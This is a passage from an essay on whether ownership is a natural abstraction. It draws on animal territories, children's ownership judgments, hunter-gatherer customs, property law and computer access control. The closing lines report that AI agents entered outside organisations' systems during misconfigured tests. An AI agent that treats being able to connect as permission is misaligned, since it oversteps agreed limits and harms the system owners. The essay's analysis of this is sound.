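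Kokko and colleagues also criticise the evidence against conventions. Researchers usually record who wins fights, but an intruder that respects ownership doesn't start one. In a study of fighting in a cichlid fish, intruders retreated without a fight in 95% of encounters, and the analysis left these out. Owners can also win most fights because they are strong, even if intruders don't respect ownership at all. Kokko and colleagues think this may describe Kemp and Wiklund's butterflies, which always began contesting immediately. To distinguish respect for ownership from the effect of owners' strength, researchers need to count how often an intruder that notices an owner challenges it, and few studies do this.

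There is good evidence that first arrivals have an advantage in many distantly related animals, and a plausible model of why this advantage would evolve repeatedly. There is much less evidence that intruders yield merely because another animal was there first. People do seem to have such a rule, at least for unowned things, but the animal studies can't show that the human rule has the same cause.

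### Where the edge of a territory runs

The first speckled wood butterfly to reach a sunspot usually keeps it. That rule doesn't specify where the sunspot ends, but in this species the edge is visible because it is where the light stops. The edge moves constantly. Davies watched one male follow the sunlight some 20 or 30 metres across the woodland floor over about six hours. A learner that knew what these butterflies want could find their territories by measuring light.

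Most territories are harder to find. Superb fairy-wrens are small Australian birds that live in groups. Ecologists who have studied one population for many years can't see its territories by looking at the ground, so they watch where neighbouring birds have aggressive encounters and draw the boundaries on a map, which they check several times a year, as *Using Landsat Satellite Imagery to Investigate Spatial and Temporal Variation* explains. The boundaries often hardly change from year to year, though the birds may relax them outside the breeding season.

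These boundaries are much like the line between the two farmers. They are close to being natural latents, but if every fairy-wren forgot its neighbours overnight, there is no reason to expect that all the new boundaries would match the old ones.

Researchers can't check this on real birds, but they can rerun a simulation. *How do animal territories form and change* describes a model in which animals wander at random over a grid and leave scent wherever they go. An animal can't enter a cell that has another's fresh scent on it, but the scent expires after a set time. Each animal's territory is the set of cells where its scent is still fresh. *Animal Interactions and the Emergence of Territoriality* uses a model of this kind to show how boundaries form and then shift as the animals move and respond to one another's scent. The same type of boundary appears in every run, but because the movement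 is random, two runs with the same rules and starting positions will generally put the boundaries in different places.

Animals could also form territories without relying on scent. *Bridging the gap between mechanistic and adaptive explanations of territory formation* (Morrell and Kokko, 2005) discusses a proposal that animals divide up space by avoiding the places where they have fought, even if winning a fight doesn't give them exclusive use of the spot. The boundary would then partly depend on where past fights happened, and an observer who missed them would have to infer their locations from where the animals now refuse to go.

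Physical features can narrow down where a territory's boundary might fall. Switzer and Lojewski (2014), in *The role of landmarks in territory maintenance by the black saddlebags dragonfly*, note that some species align their territory boundaries with conspicuous landmarks, and that this may make the territories easier to defend. The reason isn't obvious, since a landmark such as a twig on a lawn doesn't keep out a dragonfly or a wasp.

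Two neighbours could both do better by accepting a landmark as their boundary than by fighting. Suppose two animals share a strip of lawn 10 metres long, and each metre is worth 1 unit. If they fight until they have established an even split, each gets 5 units of lawn but loses 2 in the fighting, which leaves 3. If they instead treat a stick 6 metres from the western end as the boundary and don't fight, the western animal gets 6 and the eastern one gets 4. Even the eastern animal does better than it would by fighting.

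In this example any stick between 3 and 7 metres from the end would be worth accepting. If the only stick were at 8 metres, the eastern animal would get only 2 metres and would do better to fight. So a landmark can settle a boundary even if it divides the land unfairly, as long as the animal with less land still does better than it would by fighting.

A learner that knew all this could examine the lawn and guess that the boundary is at the stick. In the terms of the erasure test, the stick gives the boundary a perceptual basis, since two new animals with no history might well choose it again. But if there were sticks at 4 metres and at 6, either could mark the boundary, and the learner would have to watch the animals to find out which they used. To guess correctly, the learner must also notice the features that the animals notice. A wasp may ignore a row of pebbles that looks obvious to a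 person and use some feature that no person would pick out.

### Possession without ownership

An animal keeps a territory only as long as it can defend it. When Davies removed a male speckled wood butterfly from its patch of sunlight, another male moved in and defended the patch. Krebs's great tits lost their territories in the same way, and after several days away they had little chance of getting them back. The cricket's extra aggression began to fade soon after it lost its shelter.

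Some animals leave their territory and come back to defend it. Davies studied pied wagtails on a river, where a territory owner would feed elsewhere when food was short but return throughout the day to chase off any bird that had moved in. This is the closest of these cases to absentee ownership, but the owner still did all the enforcement itself, and no other wagtail would keep the territory for it if it failed to return.

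Humans can own something without occupying it. The western farmer can spend a year in hospital and still own his half of the field, and a neighbour who moves in meanwhile doesn't become the owner by being harder to remove. The farmer can also sell the land to somebody who has never seen it, or let a tenant farm it while he keeps the right to take it back. A speckled wood butterfly can't do any of this with a sunspot and can only stay there or leave.

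This limits how far animal territory supports the idea that property is a natural abstraction. A learner that studied many species would probably form a concept of a holder who keeps others out of a place, because the concept helps predict who will retreat and who will fight. But the learner would make many mistakes if it applied that concept unchanged to people. If Alice went on holiday for a fortnight, it would conclude that her house was vacant, and if a squatter moved in and barred the door, it would count the squatter as the new holder. An AI that protected possession in this sense would help keep Alice out.

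## What children and different cultures take ownership to be

A child who lends out a toy still thinks of it as hers, which a butterfly defending a patch of sunlight can't do. Noles and Keil (2019), in *Exploring the first possessor bias in children*, told 20 American 7- and 8-year-olds about a borrowed object, and 19 of them said the lender still owned it. Few of these children can have known any property law. If children everywhere reach such judgments before anyone explains the rules to them, the idea of ownership probably doesn't come from legal systems, though it could still come from parents.

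### Who had it first

First possession is the rule that whoever first holds an unowned thing owns it. In 2008 the psychologists Friedman and Neary found that when two characters play with a toy one after the other, and nothing else indicates whose it is, children as young as three usually say it belongs to the first one, and so do adults. *Chinese preschoolers’ ownership reasoning based on first possession heuristic* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2021) cites similar results from Canada, England and Germany.

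Friedman and Neary also found that three- and four-year-olds had trouble abandoning the rule. After one character openly gave the toy to the other, the children mostly said the first character still owned it, or guessed. They did better when the toy was a wrapped present at a birthday party, perhaps because they knew how birthdays work.

Noles and Keil studied how long this difficulty lasts when children don't have the context of a birthday party to help them. In their first experiment, 20 children aged 7 or 8, 20 aged 9 or 10 and 20 university students considered stories about two adults and an object. In the second, similar groups took part in the events themselves, always as the second party rather than the first possessor. The table shows the percentage of each group who said that the first possessor still owned the object.

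| What happened to the object | Watching: 7–8 | Watching: 9–10 | Watching: adults | Taking part: 7–8 | Taking part: 9–10 | Taking part: adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed | 95 | 80 | 100 | 83 | 95 | 100 |
| Given | 65 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sold | 45 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrown away | 75 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Stolen | 95 | 90 | 95 | 56 | 65 | 65 |

The youngest group's answers about gifts look more like uncertainty than firm belief, since 13 out of 20 is close to what guessing would produce. The uncertainty disappeared when the children received the gift themselves. But taking part also made people more likely to judge in their own favor. Among adults, 35% of those in the thief's role said that the thief now owned the object, compared with 5% of those who read about a theft. The groups are small, but the difference is a reason to worry about relying on the people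 on either side of a property boundary to say where it lies.

Children also act on their judgments. In a study by Rossano, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), two-year-olds protested when somebody took their own object or tried to throw it away, and three-year-olds also protested when the object belonged to a third person. This differs from the animal cases, since no other wagtail would defend an absent owner's stretch of river. By three, children seem to think ownership gives everyone a reason to leave an object alone, including people who have no stake in it.

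### When the finder and the maker disagree

First possession is easy for children to apply when it is the only cue they have. Li and colleagues tested what happens when it conflicts with work. They told two stories to 120 children aged 3 to 6 at a kindergarten in Kunming, in southwest China. In one story, two girls go to the seaside, one of them finds a shell, and both want it. The experimenter asked each child who should get the shell and who could take it home, then asked the child to put the shell near that girl. At every age, the children favoured the finder well above chance.

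Then the other girl makes the shell into a whistle, and both girls want it. The 3-year-olds still favoured the finder. The 4-year-olds were split, and the 5- and 6-year-olds favoured the maker. The pattern was the same for the second story, in which one boy finds a piece of wood and another makes it into a falcon.

Li and colleagues ran a second study, with 283 children, to check whether the older children were just rewarding whoever had done something to the shell. Some children heard a version in which the second character only played with the object, and children of all ages then gave it to the finder. Among those who heard about the whistle or the falcon, the older children again preferred the maker.

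The stories don't mention whether the second girl asked before she took the shell, which probably matters. Li and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Chinese adults judged who owned an object after someone other than its owner altered it. If that person was only looking after the object, the adults said it still belonged to its original owner. If the owner had lost it and that person had found it, they said it now belonged to the person who found and altered it. In an American study, 10-year-olds, 15-year-olds and adults heard about a boy who borrows a piece of wood and carves it into an eagle, and they did not agree that the eagle became his. So a maker seems to have a stronger claim against someone who merely found the material than against someone who already owned it.

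The weight children give to making something also varies between countries. In one experiment, 4-year-olds in China, Japan and Britain watched a person and a robot handle a blank sheet of paper. In all three countries, the children said the paper belonged to whichever held it first, even when that was the robot. When the second one drew a picture on it, most British children said the paper belonged to the one who drew, but the Chinese and Japanese children favoured neither. In another study, Argentine children aged 4 to 8 supported the discoverer of an object more than the person who made something from it.

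Li and colleagues suggest that stricter parenting in Asia gives children less time to explore new objects, so they take longer to appreciate labour. This is speculative, since their study didn't measure parenting. But it is fairly clear that children in several countries consider both who holds an object and who made it, and that they disagree about which should decide who owns it.

### Where the rule comes late or not at all

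The best evidence that children don't simply start out with the first possession rule comes from a study of the Kikuyu of Kenya. Kanngiesser, Rossano and Tomasello (2015) gave Kikuyu and German children ownership questions like Friedman and Neary's. German 5-year-olds used first possession, but Kikuyu children didn't until they were 8 or 9. Noles and Keil note that these Kikuyu children live in small groups and have little or no personal property, and infer that children need some exposure to private property to develop the rule.

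That inference is plausible, but a comparison of two societies can't establish it. German and Kikuyu children also differ in their schooling, and probably in how used they are to answering odd questions from strangers. McDermott and Noles (2018), in *The role of age, theory of mind, and linguistic ability*, tested two other possible causes in children aged 4 to 6: language skills and the ability to reason about other people's thoughts. Neither significantly predicted how the children's ownership judgments changed with age. This makes experience with property a more plausible cause, but doesn't show that it is the cause.

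Rochat and colleagues (2014) found even less support for the first-possession rule. They told 3- and 5-year-olds in China, the United States, Brazil and Vanuatu a story in which one character finds a toy under a tree and another character wants it. Even the 5-year-olds did not follow the rule in any of the four countries.

Li and colleagues think the toy may explain why these children behaved differently from those in their own study. Canadian preschoolers tend to assume that manufactured objects have owners, whether the objects are indoors or outdoors, and that natural objects don't. A child who hears about a toy under a tree may therefore think somebody lost it. If so, the children may have been respecting first possession after all, but that of an owner who doesn't appear in the story. Li and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test this by comparing natural and manufactured objects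 directly.

If they are right, children can often tell that a thing has an owner without knowing who the owner is. A toy looks like something people make, which is some evidence that someone owns it. But you can't tell who first had a toy or a shell by looking at it. If everybody forgot what happened on the beach, examining the shell wouldn't help them decide between the two girls.

### Meat, arrows and waterholes

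All of these studies use small objects that one person can take home. In many hunting and gathering societies, the most valuable thing anyone brings back is a large animal, and the hunter has to share it. This sharing has encouraged the idea that hunter-gatherers live in "primitive communism" and have no property rights. The anthropologist Manvir Singh argued against that idea in a 2022 essay.

Twentieth-century ethnographers recorded that among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, the meat of a large animal belonged at first to the owner of the arrow that killed it. Men lent and exchanged arrows, so the owner might not have been the hunter or even have joined the hunt. Owning the meat made him responsible for dividing it, and he could not keep it all. People who received a share gave some to their own relatives, until everyone in the camp had some. The Aché of Paraguay also shared meat widely,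 and by custom a hunter ate little or nothing of what he had killed.

The Ju/'hoansi had to share meat, but they recognised individual owners of bows, arrows, beads and other personal things, which people often gave to exchange partners. They also recognised particular groups as the owners of the land around a waterhole. Visitors were expected to ask before using its water and food, and the owners rarely refused.

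*Ownership*, an encyclopedia entry by Friedman (2025), helps explain how both can be true. It lists three rights that people often associate with ownership: to use a thing, to exclude others from it, and to give or sell it. Some accounts treat the right to exclude as central, while others treat ownership as a bundle of rights, none of them essential. If exclusion is central, the arrow's owner hardly owned the meat. If ownership is a bundle, he owned it in an unusual way, with a right to decide who got which piece and a duty to give most of it away.

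An AI that expected every owner to have the right to exclude others could do harm in such a camp. If the arrow's owner tried to keep the whole animal, the AI would protect him from his hungry neighbours, who would reasonably think it was helping him rob them. The AI would also have trouble working out who the owner was, because nothing about the carcass or the chase would show that the arrow was on loan.

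### Boyer's two systems

Friedman's entry describes three broad views of where ownership comes from. It may be a set of conventions that many societies invented separately, a theory of ownership that people are born ready to develop, or a product of culture and psychology together. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer, in *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation* (2022), argues that intuitions such as "this is hers" come from two mental systems that are not specific to ownership. One deals with competition for resources, which humans share with many animals. The other deals with cooperation that benefits everyone involved, as in sharing, joint work and trade.

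Suppose Beth picks up a stick and starts to sharpen it. Anna's competitive system tracks cues to Beth's connection with the stick, such as how often she has held it, whether she has defended it and how much she has altered it. It summarises these cues as a mental tag linking Beth to the stick. The tag varies in strength, and a strong one suggests that Beth would fight to keep the stick.

Anna's cooperative system then affects whether she respects Beth's claim. If Anna expects to gain from working with Beth, she may lose more by taking the stick than it is worth to her, so she leaves it alone. In the full model, she also expects others in their cooperative group to leave it alone, and by default she respects the possessions of everyone in the group. How much members respect a person's claim can depend on how firmly that person belongs to the group.

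Because the tags vary in strength, the model can account for cases that are hard to cover with a simple rule. A bus passenger has some claim to the seat she is sitting in, although she can't sell it when she gets off. A squatter may seem to have some right to stay in a house that everyone agrees is not his. Boyer also applies the model to places in a queue, slavery and its abolition, and the claims of indigenous peoples.

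Friedman (2023), in *Ownership and willingness to compete for resources*, calls the model a major advance and particularly likes its treatment of train seats and squatters, but he doubts that it predicts people's intuitions correctly. How hard someone will fight for a thing depends on how much they value it and how likely they are to win, yet young children know that people can own things they neither like nor want. In Rochat and colleagues' study, children across many cultures tended to say that a thing belonged to the person who had made it, but mostly not to the person who needed it more.

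In Friedman's main example, Anna is trying to catch a butterfly when Beth, who has seen her trying, catches it first. Adults and children mostly say the butterfly is Beth's, and courts usually rule the same way in such disputes. But it isn't obvious that these adults and children would expect Beth to fight harder for it than Anna would. Friedman also cites experiments in which 6- to 8-year-olds expected owners to win fights over their property, but stopped expecting this when they learned, for example, that the property was food and the owner's opponent was hungry.

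Boyer could reply that catching the butterfly is one of the cues that strengthen Beth's tag. I think this would save the prediction but somewhat weaken the theory. If the tag follows who caught the butterfly even when the other person would fight harder for it, the tag is no longer a good guide to who will fight and starts to look like a rule about ownership.

Friedman's other objection is that the system would need too much computation. People see thousands of objects a day, and tracking everybody's motivation to compete for each of them would be overwhelming and mostly useless, though it may be worth knowing who would fight over a good hunting ground. Tracking ownership seems to need less computation. Once Anna knows that some land is Beth's, she can assume that the things on it are Beth's too, including things Beth doesn't know about. She can then ignore Beth's dealings with them unless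 something, such as a sale or a rival claim, might change who owns them. The same shortcut would predict fights badly, because Beth would happily give away much of what is on her land.

Friedman suggests that people may instead use several principles about ownership, such as that making something gives you a claim to it. These principles needn't be consistent with one another, and someone may give a claim some weight without concluding that the claimant is the owner. Friedman's suggestion fits the split among the Kunming 4-year-olds quite well, but it doesn't explain why people have these principles, which Boyer at least tries to do with his model.

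Child development also poses a problem for Boyer's model, in which respect for another person's things comes first and the expectation that third parties will respect them builds on it. Children seem to develop these in the opposite order. Many three-year-olds will defend someone else's property, yet toddlers often grab toys from one another, and fights over property continue into the school years.

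Toddlers both take from and give to the same playmates, so young children probably don't take things only from those outside their cooperative circle. They may instead regard other children's claims as weaker than their own. When researchers told 4- to 7-year-olds that they could take objects from another child, they took more of the objects the other child had found than of those the other child had made, so the strength of a claim does affect their behaviour. Or the gap between children's intuitions and their behaviour may have little to do with ownership. Three-year-olds typically say that they should give half of their stickers to another child, but they keep more for themselves when they get the chance. This last explanation would challenge Boyer's account the least, since a child can have the right intuition and not act on it.

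In *Ownership psychology, its antecedents and consequences*, Boyer (2023) replies to his commentators and defends the minimalist approach. The political theorist Larry Arnhart, one of the commentators, discusses the reply on his blog, Darwinian Conservatism (2023). Arnhart thinks people extend ownership outwards from a sense of owning their own bodies, and lists seven other commentaries with a similar view. He objects that Boyer, in proposing a tag that links an agent to a thing, assumes people already see themselves as agents who can claim things.

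Boyer answers that the two systems in his model are already well supported by independent evidence, whereas his critics introduce the extended self specifically to explain ownership. He adds that evolution would have favoured early humans who recognised one another's claims to territories and tools. This is a good reason not to add a third system until the first two have failed. But Friedman objects that they do fail in some cases, and a model's simplicity doesn't make up for a wrong prediction about the butterfly.

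### The same cues in different orders

In several countries, people judge who owns a thing partly by who held it first, found it or made something from it. Children also use permission, and often infer that whoever decides whether others may use a toy owns it. Unlike the other cues, permission usually shows who already has a claim. A learner could use it to discover that a Ju/'hoansi group owned a waterhole, but not how the group came to own it.

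Children apply these cues to more than toys. Dutch and American children between about 5 and 9 apply first possession to land, and children also apply it to ideas. Some other cues people use are much harder to justify. In a British study, 3-year-olds were more likely to say that a ball belonged to a boy than to a girl, even if the girl had it first. A learner that picked up every regularity in human judgments of ownership would also learn this bias.

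People differ more in how they rank the cues for ownership than in which cues they recognise. At a kindergarten in Kunming, 3-year-olds give the whistle to the person who found it, while 6-year-olds give it to the person who made it. British 4-year-olds favour the person who draws on the paper, while Chinese and Japanese children of the same age show no clear preference. Among the Ju/'hoansi, owning the arrow counted for more than killing the animal. People who agree on every cue could therefore still disagree about who owns a particular thing.

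Even perfect agreement among humans would be limited evidence that ownership is a natural abstraction, because a common idea of ownership may depend on features that all humans share. These include bodies that need food, hands that can hold only a few things, a long childhood among people who already own things, and the evolutionary history that Boyer appeals to. Testing today's language models wouldn't remove this problem, because they learn from what people have written.

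A learner that can copy anything it wants with almost no effort, and has never had to compete for an object, would have little use for Boyer's competitive system in its own affairs. It would still find the concept of an owner very useful if it had to predict humans. To learn that children in Kunming start to side with the whistle-maker at about five, it would have to study those children.

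## Where the law draws the lines of property

The children in Kunming only had to decide which girl could take the whistle home. Modern law allows several people to have rights in the same thing at once, including people who may never go near it.

A tenant can usually keep even the landlord out until the lease ends. If the landlord borrowed money to buy the land, the bank probably has a mortgage on it, which lets the bank have the land sold if she stops paying. A neighbour may have an easement, a right to use the land for a limited purpose such as driving across it to the road. If a company owns the land, its shareholders can vote for directors and collect dividends, but their shares don't give them a right to use the land. A patent covers an invention rather than a particular object, so its holder can stop strangers from making the device out of their own metal in their own garage.

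### A bundle of rights, or a thing to keep off

Many legal theorists think that property is just a bundle of separable rights. The economist Ronald Coase wrote that a landowner really has "the right to carry out a circumscribed list of actions" (quoted in Claeys 2011). On this view, a landlord has lent one right to her tenant and given another to the neighbour who drives across her land. Merrill and Smith (2001), in *What Happened to Property in Law and Economics?*, call the bundle a commonplace of academic discourse. Smith (2011) explains that this view suits economists because they care mainly about what people expect to gain from a resource, and each right in the bundle corresponds to some gain.

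If that is all property is, a learner may have no single concept to find. "Property" would be a label for whatever rights a legislature had grouped together, and the grouping could differ between countries.

Merrill and Smith reply that the bundle leaves out how property affects strangers. A contract binds the people who made it, but a property right lets its holder exclude everybody else from a thing. Someone who walks past a hundred parked bicycles knows not to take any of them, without knowing who owns each one or whether it is rented. If each bicycle had its own rules for passers-by, she would have to read a hundred sets of rules before walking past. Merrill and Smith therefore put exclusion from a thing at the core of property, because strangers can recognise it with little effort. The tenant and the bank deal with the owner directly, so they can take the time to learn the details. Smith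 (2012), in *Property as the Law of Things*, adds that exclusion serves people's interest in using things, and that nobody has an interest in exclusion for its own sake.

Munzer (2011) objects that property law is less unified than this. The neighbour's easement is an awkward case because it can survive several changes of owner but gives him no general right to keep people off the land. In *Property 101*, Claeys (2009) thinks the core of property is closer to an exclusive right to decide how a thing is used.

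Still, the argument about strangers is a good reason to expect many societies to arrive at some form of exclusion, because attention is limited everywhere. It is a weaker reason to expect this of a society of learners that could read a hundred lists in a moment. Merrill and Smith (2011), in *Making Coasean Property More Coasean*, accept that if making and enforcing agreements cost nothing, the structure of property would not affect how efficiently people used resources.

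### Ownership outside the law

Toomey (2023), in *Property's Boundaries*, goes further and argues that ownership is a relationship of absolute control that exists outside the law. On this view, judges who decide whether something can be property are describing that relationship, accurately or not. People can own anything that somebody could in principle control absolutely, including organs, embryos and corpses, but not information that is accessible to anyone, which Toomey thinks includes personal data. He treats patents and copyright either as something legislatures created by analogy with ownership, or as a rough approximation of the control that inventors and authors have for a while.

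His main example is Henrietta Lacks, whose doctors removed cells from her tumour in 1951 and kept them for research without her consent. The cells could reproduce indefinitely outside the body, and biotechnology companies made large profits from the resulting cell line. Toomey concludes that Lacks owned the cells in her tumour but that her family has never owned the cell line, because it shares only genetic information with her cells. He adds that people in her position may have other remedies, for example under informed consent law.

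If Toomey is right that ownership exists outside the law, a learner might discover it without reading any statutes. He allows that the concept could exist metaphysically, as part of the structure of the world, or as a category of human thought, or as a social practice. His argument about judges works with any of the three, but they have very different implications for natural abstraction. If ownership is part of the structure of the world, any capable learner might find it. If it is a human category, as children's early judgments about first possession may suggest, a learner would have to study humans. If it is a practice, the learner would have to observe people who follow it.

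Toomey's theory also concerns what can be owned, which he separates from who should own what. Nobody has absolute control of a farm with a landlord, a tenant and a mortgage, but it is the kind of thing a person could control, so the theory counts it as ownable. The theory doesn't settle who may plough the farm or where its boundary lies.

### Foxes and whales

An owner has to acquire a thing before excluding others from it, and people have disagreed for centuries about what it takes to acquire a wild animal. The best-known American case is *Pierson v Post*, which New York's Supreme Court of Judicature decided in 1805. Lodowick Post was chasing a fox with his hounds when Pierson, who could see the hunt, killed the fox and carried it away. The majority held that pursuit alone did not give Post a right to the fox. He would have had one if he had trapped it, or if he had mortally wounded it and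 kept up the chase, because either would have brought it under his control. The majority wanted certainty and feared endless quarrels if people could sue over an animal they had only seen or chased.

Judge Livingston dissented. He thought a hunter with a "reasonable prospect" of catching the fox should have it, and that the parties should have taken their dispute to a panel of sportsmen. He also described an emperor's rule that gave an animal to the hunter if large hounds were chasing it, but to whoever caught it if the dogs were only beagles.

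Whalers had stronger reasons to agree on a rule. In the mid-nineteenth century one whale could be worth over $2,000, several times what an average American family earned in a year. In *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, Ellickson (1989) studied how whalers settled disputes. In the Greenland fishery, British whalers followed the fast-fish rule, under which a whale belonged to a boat as long as a line connected them. This suited right whales, which are slow and seldom broke the line.

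Sperm whales swim faster, fight harder and travel in schools. The Americans who hunted them tended to use a different rule, "iron holds the whale", under which the first crew to plant a harpoon had the claim as long as it kept up the chase. The crew could tie the harpoon to a drogue, a wooden float that tired the whale, so that the boat was free to go after others. Around the Galápagos Islands, the crew that attached the drogue shared the whale equally with the crew that finally took it.

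Suppose one crew harpoons a whale with a drogue and is still chasing it when a second crew kills it. The table shows who would get the whale under each of these rules, if the New York judges' views on foxes also applied to whales.

| Rule | Who gets the whale |
|---|---|
| Fast-fish | The second crew, because no line joined the whale to the first crew's boat |
| Iron holds the whale | The first crew, if it makes its claim before the second starts cutting up the whale |
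| Galápagos custom | Half each |
| *Pierson* majority | The second crew, unless the first had mortally wounded the whale or otherwise controlled it |
| Livingston | The first crew, if it had a reasonable prospect of a catch |

Ellickson argues that close-knit groups tend to develop rules that keep down the combined losses from disputes and bad incentives. A rule that gave a whale to whichever ship could drag it away would have encouraged ships to wait while others did the dangerous work, and no fishery adopted one. If he is right, someone who knew about the whales and boats could rule out many possible customs, although Ellickson doubts they could predict the exact one. He admits that he is explaining the rules after the fact. He also notes that whalers varied their rules by fishery and not by species, which fits his theory less well.

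Deal, in *The Law of the Whale Hunt*, disputes much of this. He thinks whalers would have agreed that the first harpoon gave a crew an advantage, but were vague about how much and usually negotiated. Courts looked for universal customs and largely invented them. According to *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish*, Americans already followed "iron holds the whale" when they hunted right whales and bowheads in the North Atlantic, so they didn't develop it to deal with sperm whales. This removes Ellickson's best example of a rule that fit the animal. A learner might still expect the first harpoon to count for something, but it would have to watch the whalers to find out when the claim lapsed and whether they split the whale.

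### How high a farm goes

Under an old common-law doctrine, a landowner also owned everything above the land, with no upper limit. Merrill and Smith note that this rule is simple because applying it requires no weighing of costs and benefits. The rule became impractical once aeroplanes could cross a continent.

In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court heard the case of a family who raised chickens near an airport in North Carolina. Military planes coming in to land passed 83 feet above their property and 18 feet above the tallest tree. About 150 chickens flew into the walls in fright and died, and the family had to give up the business. The Court rejected the old doctrine that a landowner owns all the airspace above the land, because it would let landowners sue over every flight. But it held that landowners own at least as much of that airspace as they can occupy or use with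 the land, and that flights this low and frequent had taken some of the family's property.

The Court did not decide how high that property went. Federal rules set the minimum safe altitude for ordinary flight at 300 to 1,000 feet, depending on the aircraft and conditions, so 83 feet was well below it. The Court sent the case back because the lower court had not specified how often, at what height and in what kind of plane the government had acquired the right to fly, or whether that right was permanent. In dissent, Justice Black objected to dividing the air into compartments with "imaginary metes and bounds" and wanted to leave the matter to Congress.

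An observer could learn by watching the chickens that planes at 83 feet ruin a farm and planes at 30,000 feet don't. This gives the limit some causal basis, but the harm fades gradually with height, so somebody has to choose the height at which the farmer's property ends.

### Two ways to survey land

Metes and bounds is a method of surveying in which the surveyor describes a parcel of land by following its edge. The description might run from a marked oak to a heap of stones, then along a creek and back to the oak, with a direction and distance for each straight side. With this method, settlers could shape a parcel to include good soil and leave out a swamp.

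The American rectangular survey starts from a base line and a meridian. Surveyors mark out townships six miles square and divide each into 36 sections of one square mile. "The south-east quarter of section 14" identifies 160 acres in a known township.

The rectangular description is much shorter. Picking one of the township's 144 quarter sections takes log₂ 144 ≈ 7.2 bits. For an irregular parcel with ten straight sides, suppose the surveyor gives each direction to the nearest degree and chooses each length from 256 possible values. Each side then takes log₂ 360 + log₂ 256 ≈ 16.5 bits. The last side follows from the other nine, so the shape takes about 148 bits, and specifying the parcel's starting point takes more.

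Libecap and Lueck (2011), in *The Demarcation of Land and the Role of Coordinating Property Institutions*, compared the rectangular system with metes and bounds in Ohio, where both were in use in the nineteenth century. They found that the rectangular system brought large initial gains in land value, and that the effect persisted into the twenty-first century. An earlier version of the study also found more land sales and fewer legal disputes under the rectangular system. The land under metes and bounds lay mainly in a district that Virginia had reserved for its veterans, so differences between the settlers might account for some of the gap. But the result makes sense, because a distant buyer can understand a square plot without visiting it, and squares fit together without gaps or overlaps.

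The rectangular grid is easier to describe than metes and bounds, but it would be harder to rediscover if everybody forgot it and the markers vanished, because its lines don't follow the terrain. Under metes and bounds, a learner could at least guess that some boundaries followed creeks. If a few of the grid's corners survived, the learner could calculate roughly where the others should be but would sometimes be wrong, because American law generally treats the original surveyor's corner as correct even if he put it in the wrong place.

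Legal tradition doesn't determine the choice of system either. Libecap, Lueck and O'Grady's *Large-Scale Institutional Changes* (2011) found three arrangements in Britain's temperate colonies, including both metes and bounds and a uniform grid.

### One parcel

Suppose an observer spends a year watching a fenced, square field of 40 acres, with sides 1,320 feet long, but can't read any documents. There is wheat inside the fence and cattle outside it. One farmer ploughs, sows and harvests. The neighbours stay out, except for a few people who follow a path across one corner every morning.

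The observer could infer from this that somebody holds the field, other people know to keep off it, its edge is probably at the fence, and the path is some sort of exception.

The documents would correct and add to this picture. The farmer is a tenant with three years left on his lease. A company in the city owns the land, and a bank has a mortgage on it. An earlier owner kept the mineral rights when she sold the field, so neither the farmer nor the company owns any oil underneath. The people on the path have an easement, although they would walk the same way if the farmer merely tolerated them. The eastern fence is ten feet over the boundary, so about 0.3 acres of the wheat is growing on the neighbour's land.

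The observer would see the effects of some of these rights only in an unusual year, when the company stopped paying the bank or the owner of the minerals sent a drilling rig. In an ordinary year, a field with a mortgage looks the same as a field without one. The mortgage might well be a natural latent over the bank's files and the public register, because each reveals it, but it isn't one over the wheat and the fence.

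Even the survey may not settle who owns the strip in the east. In many legal systems, someone who openly occupies land for long enough can become its owner, so the misplaced fence may eventually mark the legal boundary. The observer would need to know the age of the fence, the local rule and perhaps a court's ruling to tell whether this had happened.

If everyone forgot the lease, the mortgage and the survey, and the documents vanished too, new farmers would soon notice that wheat is worth sowing only if other people leave it alone until the harvest. They would probably reinvent the practice of keeping off a field that someone else has sown, and they might well adopt the existing fence as its edge, even on the side where the fence is ten feet off the surveyed line. But they could not learn from the field that the oil beneath it had a separate owner.

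## Personal data and computer systems

Alice keeps family photographs and DNA test results on her laptop. A burglar who stole the laptop would deprive her of it, but someone who copied the files over the internet would leave the originals in place, and she might never notice. So the theory that property is about keeping strangers off a thing fits the laptop better than the information on it.

An AI that respects Alice's boundaries might have to stay out of her computer and accounts, or it might have to leave alone information about her, wherever it is kept. These duties are different because her sister could publish a great deal about Alice without touching her laptop, and an intruder could break into the laptop without finding any information about her.

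### What encryption and access control stop

Encryption scrambles a file using a secret number called the key, and anyone with the key can restore the file. A common key length is 128 bits, which allows 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ different keys. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Cryptographers have searched for decades and know of no practical short cut, though nobody has proved that none exists. Encryption gives the boundary a causal basis, because it keeps out people without the key even if they have never heard of Alice or think her files should be theirs.

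Encryption doesn't stop a thief from copying or deleting the scrambled file. It also doesn't stop somebody from reading over Alice's shoulder once she has unlocked it.

The leakage test counts bits regardless of how much computing it takes to extract them, so it can count encrypted data as leaked. Suppose Alice's diary contains a million bits of information and she encrypts it with a 128-bit key. Someone who has the encrypted file needs at most 128 more bits to recover the whole diary, so the file must carry at least 999,872 bits about it. By this measure nearly all of the diary has leaked, although nobody without the key can read it. To count encryption as a boundary, the test would have to measure what a learner with limited computing power could find out.

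Access control is a program that checks who is making a request, and what that person may do, before the computer carries it out. It can stop only the requests that go through it. A thief who takes out the disk and connects it to another computer can read the files, unless the owner has encrypted them.

### Being able to get in and being allowed in

A system is reachable if an outsider's requests to it work. Access is authorised if whoever has the right to permit it has done so. If a hospital mistakenly leaves a folder of X-rays open to anyone who types the right address, strangers can reach the folder without the hospital's permission. If a company sacks an employee and forgets to close her account, her password still works although her permission has ended. Someone who forgets the password to their own email has permission but can't get in.

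A learner that only tested which systems let it in would be wrong in all three cases. Staying out of every system it hadn't been explicitly invited to enter wouldn't solve the problem either, because most public websites are intentionally open to strangers. The hospital's folder and a newspaper's front page may respond identically to a request.

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that their agents had entered outside organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. People agree on which systems a test may target, and an agent's ability to connect to a system is not evidence that the agreement covers it.

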